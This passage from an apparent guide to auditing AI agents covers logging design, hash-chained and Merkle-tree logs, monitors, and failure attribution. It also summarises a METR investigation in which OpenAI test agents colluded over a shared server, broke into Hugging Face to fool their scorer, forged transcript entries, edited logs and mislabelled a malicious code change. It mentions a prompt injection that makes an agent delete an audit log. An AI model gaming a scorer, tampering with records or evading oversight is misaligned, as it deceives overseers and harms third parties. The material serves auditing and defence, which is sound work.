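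| Time | Reservation | Amount | Paid to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | R123 | $420 | original card | accepted |
| 10:07 | R207 | $95 | original card | accepted |
| 10:15 | R311 | $610 | original card | accepted |

A supervisor may have approved the refund for R123 at 10:01, or the agent may have paid it without asking anyone. The log would contain the same row in either case, so no analysis of it can determine which happened. More rows like this one would not help, because they would not record approvals either.

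Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let F_π be the set of fields needed to check a rule π, and let F̂(sᵢ) be the fields that the log preserves about step sᵢ. The rule is decidable only if

F_π ⊆ ⋃ F̂(sᵢ)

where the union runs over every step that could bear on the rule, including approval steps. If one required field is missing from all of these steps, the condition fails. The outcome is then ⊥, meaning "undecidable from this record", rather than "comply" or "violate". (This differs from undecidability in Turing's sense. A program could check the supervisor rule easily if it had the approver's name.)

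Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition. The result matters because engineers choose which fields to log before the first run, and later analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace anywhere.

The definition is slightly too strict for rules with conditions. The 95-dollar refund for R207 complies with the supervisor rule whether or not anyone approved it, yet the definition makes the rule undecidable for the whole log. If the airline checked each refund separately, it could confirm that all the small ones comply, and only the large refunds, which the rule is meant to control, would be undecidable.

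Adding a column for the approver may not be enough. The entry "J. Smith" is enough only if another record shows that Smith was a supervisor that day and had seen the amount of 420 dollars. A safer method is to write the rules first, list what a program would need in order to check each one, and design the log from that list.

The AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues used to test their monitor rules lacked fields that some rules need. The recorded runs had no data on approvals and, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no timestamps. Some rules could not be checked even if the log had every necessary field. The result covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, which excludes a rule such as "never disclose information that could identify the customer".

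### What to record

The harness should write the log, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes links in a trace that the harness records as they happen, links that a person or model infers later, and links that the agent declares, such as "I refunded the ticket because the booking was five hours old." The text a model writes while reasoning is also output, and it may not reflect the computation that led to the refund. The log should include such text and label where it came from.

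The table below combines fields from these three works with those that earlier parts of the cancellation example call for.

| Part of the record | Fields | What it could settle about R123 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | run, step, harness clock time | whether the "not flown" check came before the cancellation |
| Model input | the complete prompt, including instructions, tool descriptions, recalled memories and summaries | whether the model had the 24-hour rule in front of it |
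| Versions | model, settings, harness, tools, rules in force | which refund limit applied that day |
| Tool calls | tool, all arguments, full result or error | how much the airline paid, and to which card |
| Blocked attempts | the proposed call, the rule that blocked it, what the agent tried next | whether the agent first tried a larger refund |
| Retries | attempt number, idempotency key, outcome | whether two requests were one refund or two |
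| Approvals | who approved, in what role, the exact action, the time, how often the harness used the approval | whether the customer's "yes" covered 420 dollars |
| Responsibility | who made the request, which agents passed it on, which permission they used | who set the refund in motion |

The number of uses belongs in the approvals row because, as Khan's restart tests showed, a harness can act on one approval several times.

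The log needs the complete prompt because it can differ from what the customer wrote. When a long run approaches the limit of the context window, many harnesses replace earlier messages with a summary (compaction). Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the summaries kept, on average, only 17 per cent of users' stated constraints. If a customer writes "refund my card, no vouchers" and the summary omits "no vouchers", a reviewer with only a log of tool calls would see the agent issue a voucher for no apparent reason. To find the cause, the reviewer also needs the summary and the messages it replaced.

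Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose a record at each of eight points where the harness moves information: reading a result, assembling the prompt, compacting it, writing to long-term memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back, and delegating to another agent. They tested the design on 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
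| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| A standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| All eight points, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% |
| All eight points, all checks | 98.3% | 0% |

The test favours the new design because several of the six kinds of fault that Shah and Kathrotia chose arise in memory, summaries or rollbacks, which a tool-call log does not record. They ran each kind 20 times, and the tool-call log detected the fault in 20 of the 120 runs (16.7 per cent), a number equal to the runs for one kind of fault. The test shows that a tool-call log misses faults of these kinds, but not how many it would miss in ordinary use.

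### How much space a full log takes

The harness can store each new piece of text once and keep, for every model call, an ordered list of the hashes of the pieces in its prompt. A reviewer can then rebuild every prompt exactly, and the log takes less space because each prompt repeats most of the one before. In a run of 100 calls where each call adds 1,000 tokens, the complete prompts add up to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of text. Storing each piece once reduces the text to about 0.4 megabytes.

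Shah and Kathrotia use the same principle. Their records hold hashes, labels and pointers, and average 524 bytes. A run with a thousand records takes about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would take about half a terabyte, not counting the stored text. The time per record is negligible, with medians between 12 and 82 microseconds depending on the type of record.

A thousand screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, and the harness can't retake them later because the screen will have changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant region of each image, or only the differences between consecutive images.

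### Chaining records with hashes

A complete log is still weak evidence if the people who keep it can rewrite it. Wang and colleagues compared tracing systems and found none whose description reported protection against later changes to the log. Their selection is not exhaustive, and a description may omit protection that the system has, but logs usually seem to be kept in a file or database that the operator can edit, shorten or reorder.

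The standard protection uses hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that Pollard computes for each step. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each one is 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it:

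hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, and the first record uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Suppose the log for R123 has five records:

1. The agent looks up R123.
2. The "not flown" check returns true.
3. A supervisor refuses the refund.
4. The agent cancels R123.
5. The agent refunds 420 dollars anyway.

After a complaint, someone at the airline changes "refuses" to "approves" in record 3. A reviewer's program then recomputes each record's hash from the record's content and the previous hash in the log, and compares the result with the stored hash. Its findings depend on how much the forger has rewritten.

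| What the forger rewrites | Records 1 and 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 | Record 5 | Last hash against an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the text of record 3 | pass | **fails** | passes | passes | same |
| the text and hash of record 3 | pass | passes | **fails** | passes | same |
| the text of record 3 and the hashes of 3, 4 and 5 | pass | passes | passes | passes | **different** |

In the first case, the new text no longer matches the stored hash. In the second, the forger has replaced that hash too, so record 3 looks sound, but the check fails at record 4 because its hash covers the old hash of record 3. In the third, the forger has recomputed every hash from record 3 onwards, so the whole log is consistent. Only the final hash reveals the change, and a reviewer needs a copy of the original to notice it, so protecting the entire log comes down to protecting that 32-byte hash.

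### What a signature adds

A digital signature stops most people from carrying out the third forgery. The harness signs each new hash with a private key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. A forger without the private key can still recompute the hashes but cannot sign them.

The airline itself does have the private key. It can change record 3, recompute the later hashes, sign them all again and give the reviewer a log that passes every check. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

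- Level 0 has no protection.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them together.
- Level 2 adds a hash chain.
- Level 3 adds signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the original system.

The scale doesn't account for who holds the signing key. A signed log is stronger than an unsigned one against an outside attacker. But if the airline itself is dishonest, an unsigned chain whose last hash the customer already has is better evidence than a chain that only the airline has signed.

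Signing also has to begin with the first record. If the airline signs its log after the complaint arrives, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, but not that the log was accurate when it was signed.

### Proving that one record belongs among a million

To check a single record in a hash chain, a reviewer needs data on every record between it and the last hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event's place in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own structure needed 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

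They used a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates one with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. A second level combines them in pairs, so that C is the hash of A and B together, and G is the hash of D and F. The root at the top is the hash of C and G. If a reviewer already has the root, the airline can prove that record 3 is in the log by sending that record along with F and C:

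1. The reviewer hashes record 3, which gives D.
2. The reviewer hashes D and F together, which gives G.
3. The reviewer hashes C and G together and compares the result with the root.

If even one letter of record 3 were different, the last step would give a different root. The proof takes two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of a million records, or about 2²⁰, therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

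This proves that the record is in some log with that root. A dishonest airline could still keep two logs and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator. It could also return to an old version of the log, discard the later records and add different ones. Crosby and Wallach therefore added a second kind of proof, which shows that a later log extends an earlier one. In their example, the log has three records at the first check and seven at the second. Four hashes are enough to connect the two: one for records 1 and 2 combined, one for record 3, one for record 4, and one for records 5 to 7 combined. An auditor can recompute the old root from the hashes covering records 1 to 3, treating the remaining places as empty, and the new root from all four hashes. If both roots match, the first three records have not changed.

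The method relies on outsiders to detect tampering because it treats the keeper of the log as untrusted. Whoever adds an event must immediately send the new root to auditors, the auditors must compare the roots they receive, and at least one auditor must be honest. Tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log. The method needs only modest computing power. In 2009, the prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

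### Private data and deletion

A log of every prompt contains customers' names, medical notes, confidential documents and sometimes passwords, so it is a target for theft. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the full text in a separate store, either encrypted or with restricted access, and put only hashes of sensitive identifiers in the record.

An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short value well. A reservation code of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes, which mix in a secret key so that nobody without the key can run this search. Hashing doesn't work for screenshots, because a reviewer needs to see the picture, so the harness has to black out personal details before it stores the image.

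Deletion is hard to reconcile with tamper evidence. Suppose a customer asks the airline to erase a medical note that appears in record 3. If the airline deletes the text from the record, the hash check fails there, just as it would for a forgery. If the record contains only a keyed hash of the note, and the note itself is stored separately, the airline can erase the note without breaking the chain. A reviewer can then see that a note existed but can't read it or evaluate any rule that depends on its content.

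Wang and colleagues describe this as two conflicting goals. They raise the option of protecting only the structure of the trace, meaning which records exist, how they connect and in what order. An outsider could then detect a deleted or reordered record without seeing any customer's data. But if the protected structure includes no hash of each record's content, changing an amount from 420 to 240 dollars would go undetected.

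Crosby and Wallach's tree offers a partial solution for old records. The airline can delete those that meet an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. Which rules are acceptable depends partly on how long the law requires the airline to keep its records and partly on the agent's memory. If the agent saved a fact from a conversation for later use, Shah and Kathrotia want the relevant part of the conversation kept for as long as the saved fact, since a reviewer could not otherwise trace its source.

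### What hashes and signatures cannot detect

An event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. If a script issues a refund in a way that bypasses the monitor on the refund tool, the refund can also be absent from the log, and the log will still pass every check. An attacker can also flood the harness with events so that some records are lost. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged channels and flooding as open problems in their design. The airline can reduce the risk of unlogged refunds by giving the payment password only to the harness. It can also find omissions by checking the payment service's own list of refunds for any without a matching log record.

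Records missing from the end are just as hard to detect. If someone removes records 4 and 5 from the log for R123, records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain, so the agent appears to have stopped after the supervisor refused. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed chain in which the check caught every kind of altered entry but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

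The airline can remedy this by giving the latest hash to someone it does not control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that groups events into hash trees and publishes each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The events stay private, and publishing one root for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. But the newest events have no outside protection until the next root is published, and a cancellation with six events could easily fall within that interval. The airline could protect these events by including the latest hash in its closing message to the customer.

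A restart can open a similar gap. The tool gateway in *Governed MCP* (2026) begins a new hash chain each time the system starts, so someone could remove all the records from one run without breaking the chains for the others. To link the chains, the first record after a restart would have to include the last hash from before it.

The most direct threat is an agent that can write to its own log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Instructions hidden in the feedback lead it to send a database command that also deletes a table named "audit_log". A copy of the latest hash stored outside the system would reveal the deletion but could not restore the records. The log must therefore be stored where the agent's tools and passwords give it no access, with a second copy elsewhere.

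Even an agent that can only add entries is dangerous, because it could write "supervisor approves the refund" just before making the refund. The hash chain would protect that false entry like any other. A hash can show that a record has not changed since the harness stored it, but not whether the record was true.

### The Aegis measurements

Yuan, Su and Zhao's system, Aegis, combines a monitor with a signed log. It extracts all the text from the arguments of an agent's call, compares it with 22 fixed patterns of dangerous content and applies the operator's own rules. A call that needs a person's decision can wait for up to five minutes. Aegis records each decision in a hash chain, signed with the agent's own key.

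| Measure | Result | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 48 of 48 | attacks that the researchers selected from known techniques |
| False alarms | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | harmless calls from workflows resembling real use |
| Added delay, median | 8.3 milliseconds | 1,000 calls on a local installation |
| Added delay, 99th percentile | 23.1 milliseconds | the same 1,000 calls |

The perfect score on the 48 attacks is weak evidence about attacks in general. Even if they were a random sample of what an airline will face, Aegis could still miss up to about 6 per cent of attacks (at 95 per cent confidence). They are not a random sample. The set contains 11 cases of database injection, 11 of prompt injection, 8 of shell injection and 18 others, mostly from the categories that the patterns cover. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss new variants. The test shows that Aegis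 recognises familiar attacks, including some hidden 20 levels deep in a call's arguments. It doesn't cover the mistakes that have troubled the airline throughout, such as a refund of 420 dollars for a flight the customer has already taken. That refund contains no suspicious text, so only a rule about refunds could stop it.

The false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, or about one needless interruption in a run of 100 calls, is also specific to the test set. All six false alarms came from harmless database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, which resembles a common form of attack. An agent that writes many such queries would trigger far more false alarms, while one limited to the airline's four tools might trigger none.

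The delay is the most convincing of the three results, because a model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. A remote installation would add network time. Yuan and colleagues list four parts of the delay: extracting the text, the round trip to the checking server, classifying the call and applying the rules. They don't mention signing or storing the record, but other measurements suggest these steps are quick. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call, mostly verifying signatures, took about 174 millionths of a second.

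Yuan and colleagues report these measurements but no experiment in which someone altered, deleted or forged a record and a reviewer tried to detect it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues nevertheless use the results as their main evidence that protected logs are practical for agents. Two of the three people who built Aegis also worked on that paper, which acknowledges that all its evidence comes from its authors' own tools and that independent replication would strengthen the case. Aegis also falls short on responsibility, one of the paper's five conditions. Its records identify the agent that made a call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the request. The airline could therefore prove that a particular sub-agent refunded R123 without knowing who had told it to.

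## Reviewing an agent's behaviour after the fact

A reviewer works backwards from a known harm, such as a refund for a flight the customer has already taken. The reviewer secures the record, rebuilds the timeline, finds the first wrong step, tests the suspected cause, and works out who was responsible. Changes to the agent's limits or rules come last because they can destroy evidence.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) addresses many of these issues for a real incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

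### The break-in and its investigators

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code, the flag, as proof. Its designers estimate that the task is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs because the specified weakness can't be exploited. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed that a server supplying software packages to all of them could also hold messages. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to private data.

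Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from the published report. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted the removal in the report.

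### Securing the record

After a wrong refund, the airline should pause the agent if it is still serving customers. The airline should then copy the log, the prompts, the version numbers and the payment service's own list of refunds before anyone corrects the booking or edits the agent's instructions.

OpenAI lost evidence by replacing a server without first copying its storage. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on the package server. OpenAI investigated, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages that agents had left on an earlier board. METR's researchers saw only one transcript (the stored trace of one agent's run, including its written reasoning) from before 6 July.

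The records available for the main incident were a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts.

Because they had two records, the researchers could use the board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. In an early set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, they found the agents behind only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a plain text search for the board's address. With these, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to an agent but not to the action. They could not trace the remaining message.

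With one miss in a sample of 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5 per cent, so the sample only just supports METR's estimate that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Many transcripts have gaps, so together they record only a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did.

### Rebuilding the timeline and counting the agents

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. To check the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst had an error of about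 nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches that have few of them. A harness that stores its own clock time with every event makes this estimation unnecessary.

The figure of 1,200 agents is close to a simple count, since 1,196 transcripts contained the board's address. The figure of 700 attackers involves more judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching for leaked credentials. A narrower definition of an attacker would give a smaller number.

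The names on the board were an unreliable way to count agents because any agent could post under any name. One admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Transcripts show which agent actually posted each message, so the researchers matched messages to transcripts and concluded that a name usually did belong to one agent.

The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. Some agents took control of the part of the system that executed their tool calls, so the transcript recorded a different command from the one that ran. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found false entries like this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the entries it found were small, obvious tests, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to find.

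A record made by the harness is better evidence than an agent's own account only if the agent cannot alter the harness. Agents edited the logs they could reach, but this did not affect METR's evidence because OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post from October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

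### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose the airline's agent refunds R123 after the customer has flown the first part of the trip. The log contains these events:

| Step | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up R123 | 420 dollars, booked five hours ago |
| 2 | check "not flown" on R132 | true |
| 3 | ask the customer to confirm | yes |
| 4 | cancel R123 | cancelled |
| 5 | refund 420 dollars | accepted |

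The agent went wrong at step 2, where it swapped two digits and checked someone else's booking, but the airline didn't lose money until step 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the visible problem at the end, which it calls the "final failure symptom", from the decisive step, which may come much earlier.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake at t is decisive if this turns failure into success. Several steps may qualify, and the definition picks the earliest:

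t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Correcting step 2 makes the check return "false", and the agent then refuses the refund. Step 4 also qualifies, because the agent could still have noticed the mismatch there and refused. The definition selects step 2, which reasonably identifies where the run went wrong but is less useful for deciding what to fix. The airline can't guarantee that a model will never swap digits, but a monitor that enforces *Soteria*'s "not flown" rule would block step 4 whatever caused the error.

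Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, partly because they had to revisit web pages to check whether an agent had missed information or the information was not there. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the tasks with the labelled steps corrected, so the labels are informed judgements based on the logs.

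They then had language models find the step in three ways:

- A model reads the whole log and names the step.
- A model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. It will stop too early if that mistake was harmless.
- A model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half. A log of 64 steps takes six such decisions, and if each is right 80 per cent of the time, all six are right only 26 per cent of the time.

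The best result was 14.2 per cent for identifying the step that caused the failure and 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible. On Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built system of five agents, the best score for the step was 8.77 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Identifying the agent is easier, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, because a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. An airline with a single agent would learn nothing from the agent score, since there is only one agent to name.

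These scores average together tests in which the model knew the correct answer to the original task and tests in which it did not. They also come from models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which much stronger models have since replaced, so they are only a starting point for estimating what a reviewer can expect now.

Later methods no longer rely on simply asking a general model. AgenTracer trains a small model on 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a method that scores every action and picks out the one with the lowest score. This method could pick the wrong action on R123, because refunding a flown ticket may well score lower than a check with two digits swapped.

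METR's experience suggests that current models are far better at finding a specified event than at judging which events matter. GPT-5.6 Sol traced 93 messages to the exact action in a very large body of text. But its reports often failed to highlight the most important findings, and in one case it summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

No single agent's action meets the definition when many agents would have made the same mistake. One agent founded the main message board on 8 July, but correcting that action would probably have changed little, because other agents had set up a different board on the same server about five hours earlier. Reviewers have to look at what all the agents had in common, which in this case was a shared server and impossible tasks.

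### Written reasoning as evidence

The harness can record that an agent issued a refund, but it is harder to establish why. Much of the evidence for the agent's reasons is text that the agent wrote itself, either while working or in its final message.

The agents' written reasoning changed the findings about the attack on Hugging Face. It indicated that they broke into the site, which held records of earlier test runs, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Without that reasoning, they would have appeared to be stealing answers. They had worked out how to compute the flags within hours of founding the board, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had computed.

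METR had its analysis agents tag the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 agents could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
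| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each case, it chose understanding the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and finding solutions or other agents' runs in about 30 per cent.

The agents' conduct supports this reading, because agents that could already compute the flags had little use for an answer key. The percentages are uncertain because METR did not have time to check the tags in detail and the two main motives often overlapped. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the tagging, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. About 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of the same model.

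An agent's written reasoning can be poor evidence because it can leave things out or give a reason that did not drive the action. METR searched for agents that tried to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, even though at least 20 per cent showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so they may not have learned to treat it as something a scorer would see. If a model had learned to make its reasoning look good, that reasoning would deserve less trust.

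The absence of a stated intention in an agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence that the agent had no such intention. The searches found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but one agent submitted its malicious change to Hugging Face's code under the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics". That false description is evidence of concealment, whether or not the agent wrote down an intention to conceal.

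An agent's report to its user can be incomplete even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead. Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs, finishes the work without it and doesn't mention this in its closing message. A reviewer who has only that message may think the work is complete, but could find the failed attempt in the harness's record.

### Testing the cause and assigning responsibility

Rerunning the agents with one input changed could test the stated motive. If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, agents that knew the scorer did not read transcripts should have been much less likely to attack.

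About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. METR could not run this experiment on that model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Deactivation was a reasonable precaution, but it left the finding about motive as an interpretation of text and conduct. METR's view that impossible tasks helped to cause the attack is also an interpretation. The transcripts strongly support it, since agents often wrote that their task was impossible just before they looked for a way to cheat, but nobody has rerun the test with only solvable tasks.

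The agreed questions did not cover everything about the incident. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Some questions within its remit also remain unanswered. For example, the researchers do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether those agents would eventually have fooled the scorer.

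Responsibility is hard to divide among agents that give each other work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with that agent.

Tracing the work back to the agent that first assigned it does not settle who should have prevented the harm. In the R123 example, the agent swapped the digits, but the airline let it cancel bookings without a rule that compared the two reservation numbers. Attributing the harm to the model's mistake is accurate but identifies nothing the airline can repair. At OpenAI, people decided which server the agents shared, approved the restart of the experiments on 7 July and gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days. METR reports these facts without judging the people, because the company's investigation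 and planned repairs were outside the report's scope.

### When the log is missing

A reviewer without a log can look for other parties' records. The payment service has a record of what it paid, and Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion. Agent-written text is harder to trace because people copy it into emails and reports without noting which agent wrote it.

Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides an agent's identity in the text it writes. As the agent writes, the method slightly shifts its next-token probabilities in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A reviewer with the keys can then slide a window along the finished text, score how well each stretch fits each agent's pattern, and mark a boundary where the best match changes.

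In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Without any information identifying the agents, its accuracy fell to between 21.51 and 24.45 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.17 per cent for other methods. Picking an agent at random would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the test is harder than picking one agent from the team. Even so, the method was wrong more than three-quarters of the time without identifying information, which is too often to support an accusation.

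Even the higher scores cover only part of what a log would contain. The method might show that the refund agent wrote the message to the customer, but not how much it paid or whether anyone approved the payment. Nian and colleagues say that the method can neither check whether an agent followed a policy nor repair a record that someone has altered. The operator also has to switch it on before the run, and could have set up a log then instead.

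### More text than people can read

A complete log can be too long for a person to read. Most of METR's transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 working years.

The problem also arises in ordinary testing. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. One of those takes 40 minutes to read, so a person can't read thousands of them.

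METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked samples by hand and found serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for tampering missed the false entries made by the agent that had founded the message board. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

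If an analysis agent reports that a certain action posted a certain message, a person can check that one place in the transcript, but they would have to read all the transcripts to confirm a report that agents rarely tried to deceive people. A reviewer can make findings easier to check by asking the agent to cite exact entries, and can plant a few known examples of the behaviour in question in the transcripts to measure how many the search misses.

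Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. METR's first set of transcripts left out most of the attack, and the researchers learned this only because they asked for enough data to test it. In July 2026, METR had called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR wanted answered, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and narrower ones to supply basic facts sooner.

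Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Broad access matters for a review because investigators often don't know which records they need until they have read the first ones.

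### Repairs after a harm that nobody can undo

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which stopped them from taking more, but they had already shared private database records on the message board. No finding by METR could make those records private again. The airline may recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot take back a medical note that its agent has sent to a stranger.

A review can still prevent the next case if the repair addresses the cause. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI closed the weakness that had given agents administrator access to the package server, but agents could still leave messages for each other there. OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July, a new message board appeared the next day, and by 13 July agents had administrator credentials again. The transcript from 26 June that METR saw had already shown an agent discovering messages from others, so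 there was evidence before the restart that a broader repair was needed.

The airline can fix the R123 error by enforcing the "not flown" rule, including the check that the reservation numbers match. It can test the rule on its stored traces before switching it on. Suppose the rule flags 12 of the last 10,000 cancellations. If 9 were wrong refunds, the airline has found 8 mistakes besides R123 that nobody had reported. If the other 3 were legitimate, perhaps because the reservation number had changed during a rebooking, the airline can correct the rule before it blocks a customer. The R123 trace then becomes a permanent test case for later versions of the agent.

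A review is less useful the longer it takes. If an agent handles 200 cancellations a day and gets one in 200 wrong, it makes about one wrong refund a day. METR published its report 44 days after the end of the period it investigated. If the airline's review took as long, the agent would make about 44 more wrong refunds. The airline should therefore add a crude limit immediately, such as requiring a person to approve every refund, and replace it with a more precise rule when the cause is clear. If even one repeat of an error would be unacceptable, as with medical notes, the approval requirement should stay.

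## What laws and standards require, and the case for and against requiring more

METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI had kept transcripts. A customer who disputes the R123 refund likewise depends on what the airline chose to record. A legal duty to keep logs would remove that choice. Most existing rules relevant to agents call for logs or for someone to be accountable. Fewer call for limits on what an agent can do, and hardly any mention determinism.

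### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging in "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

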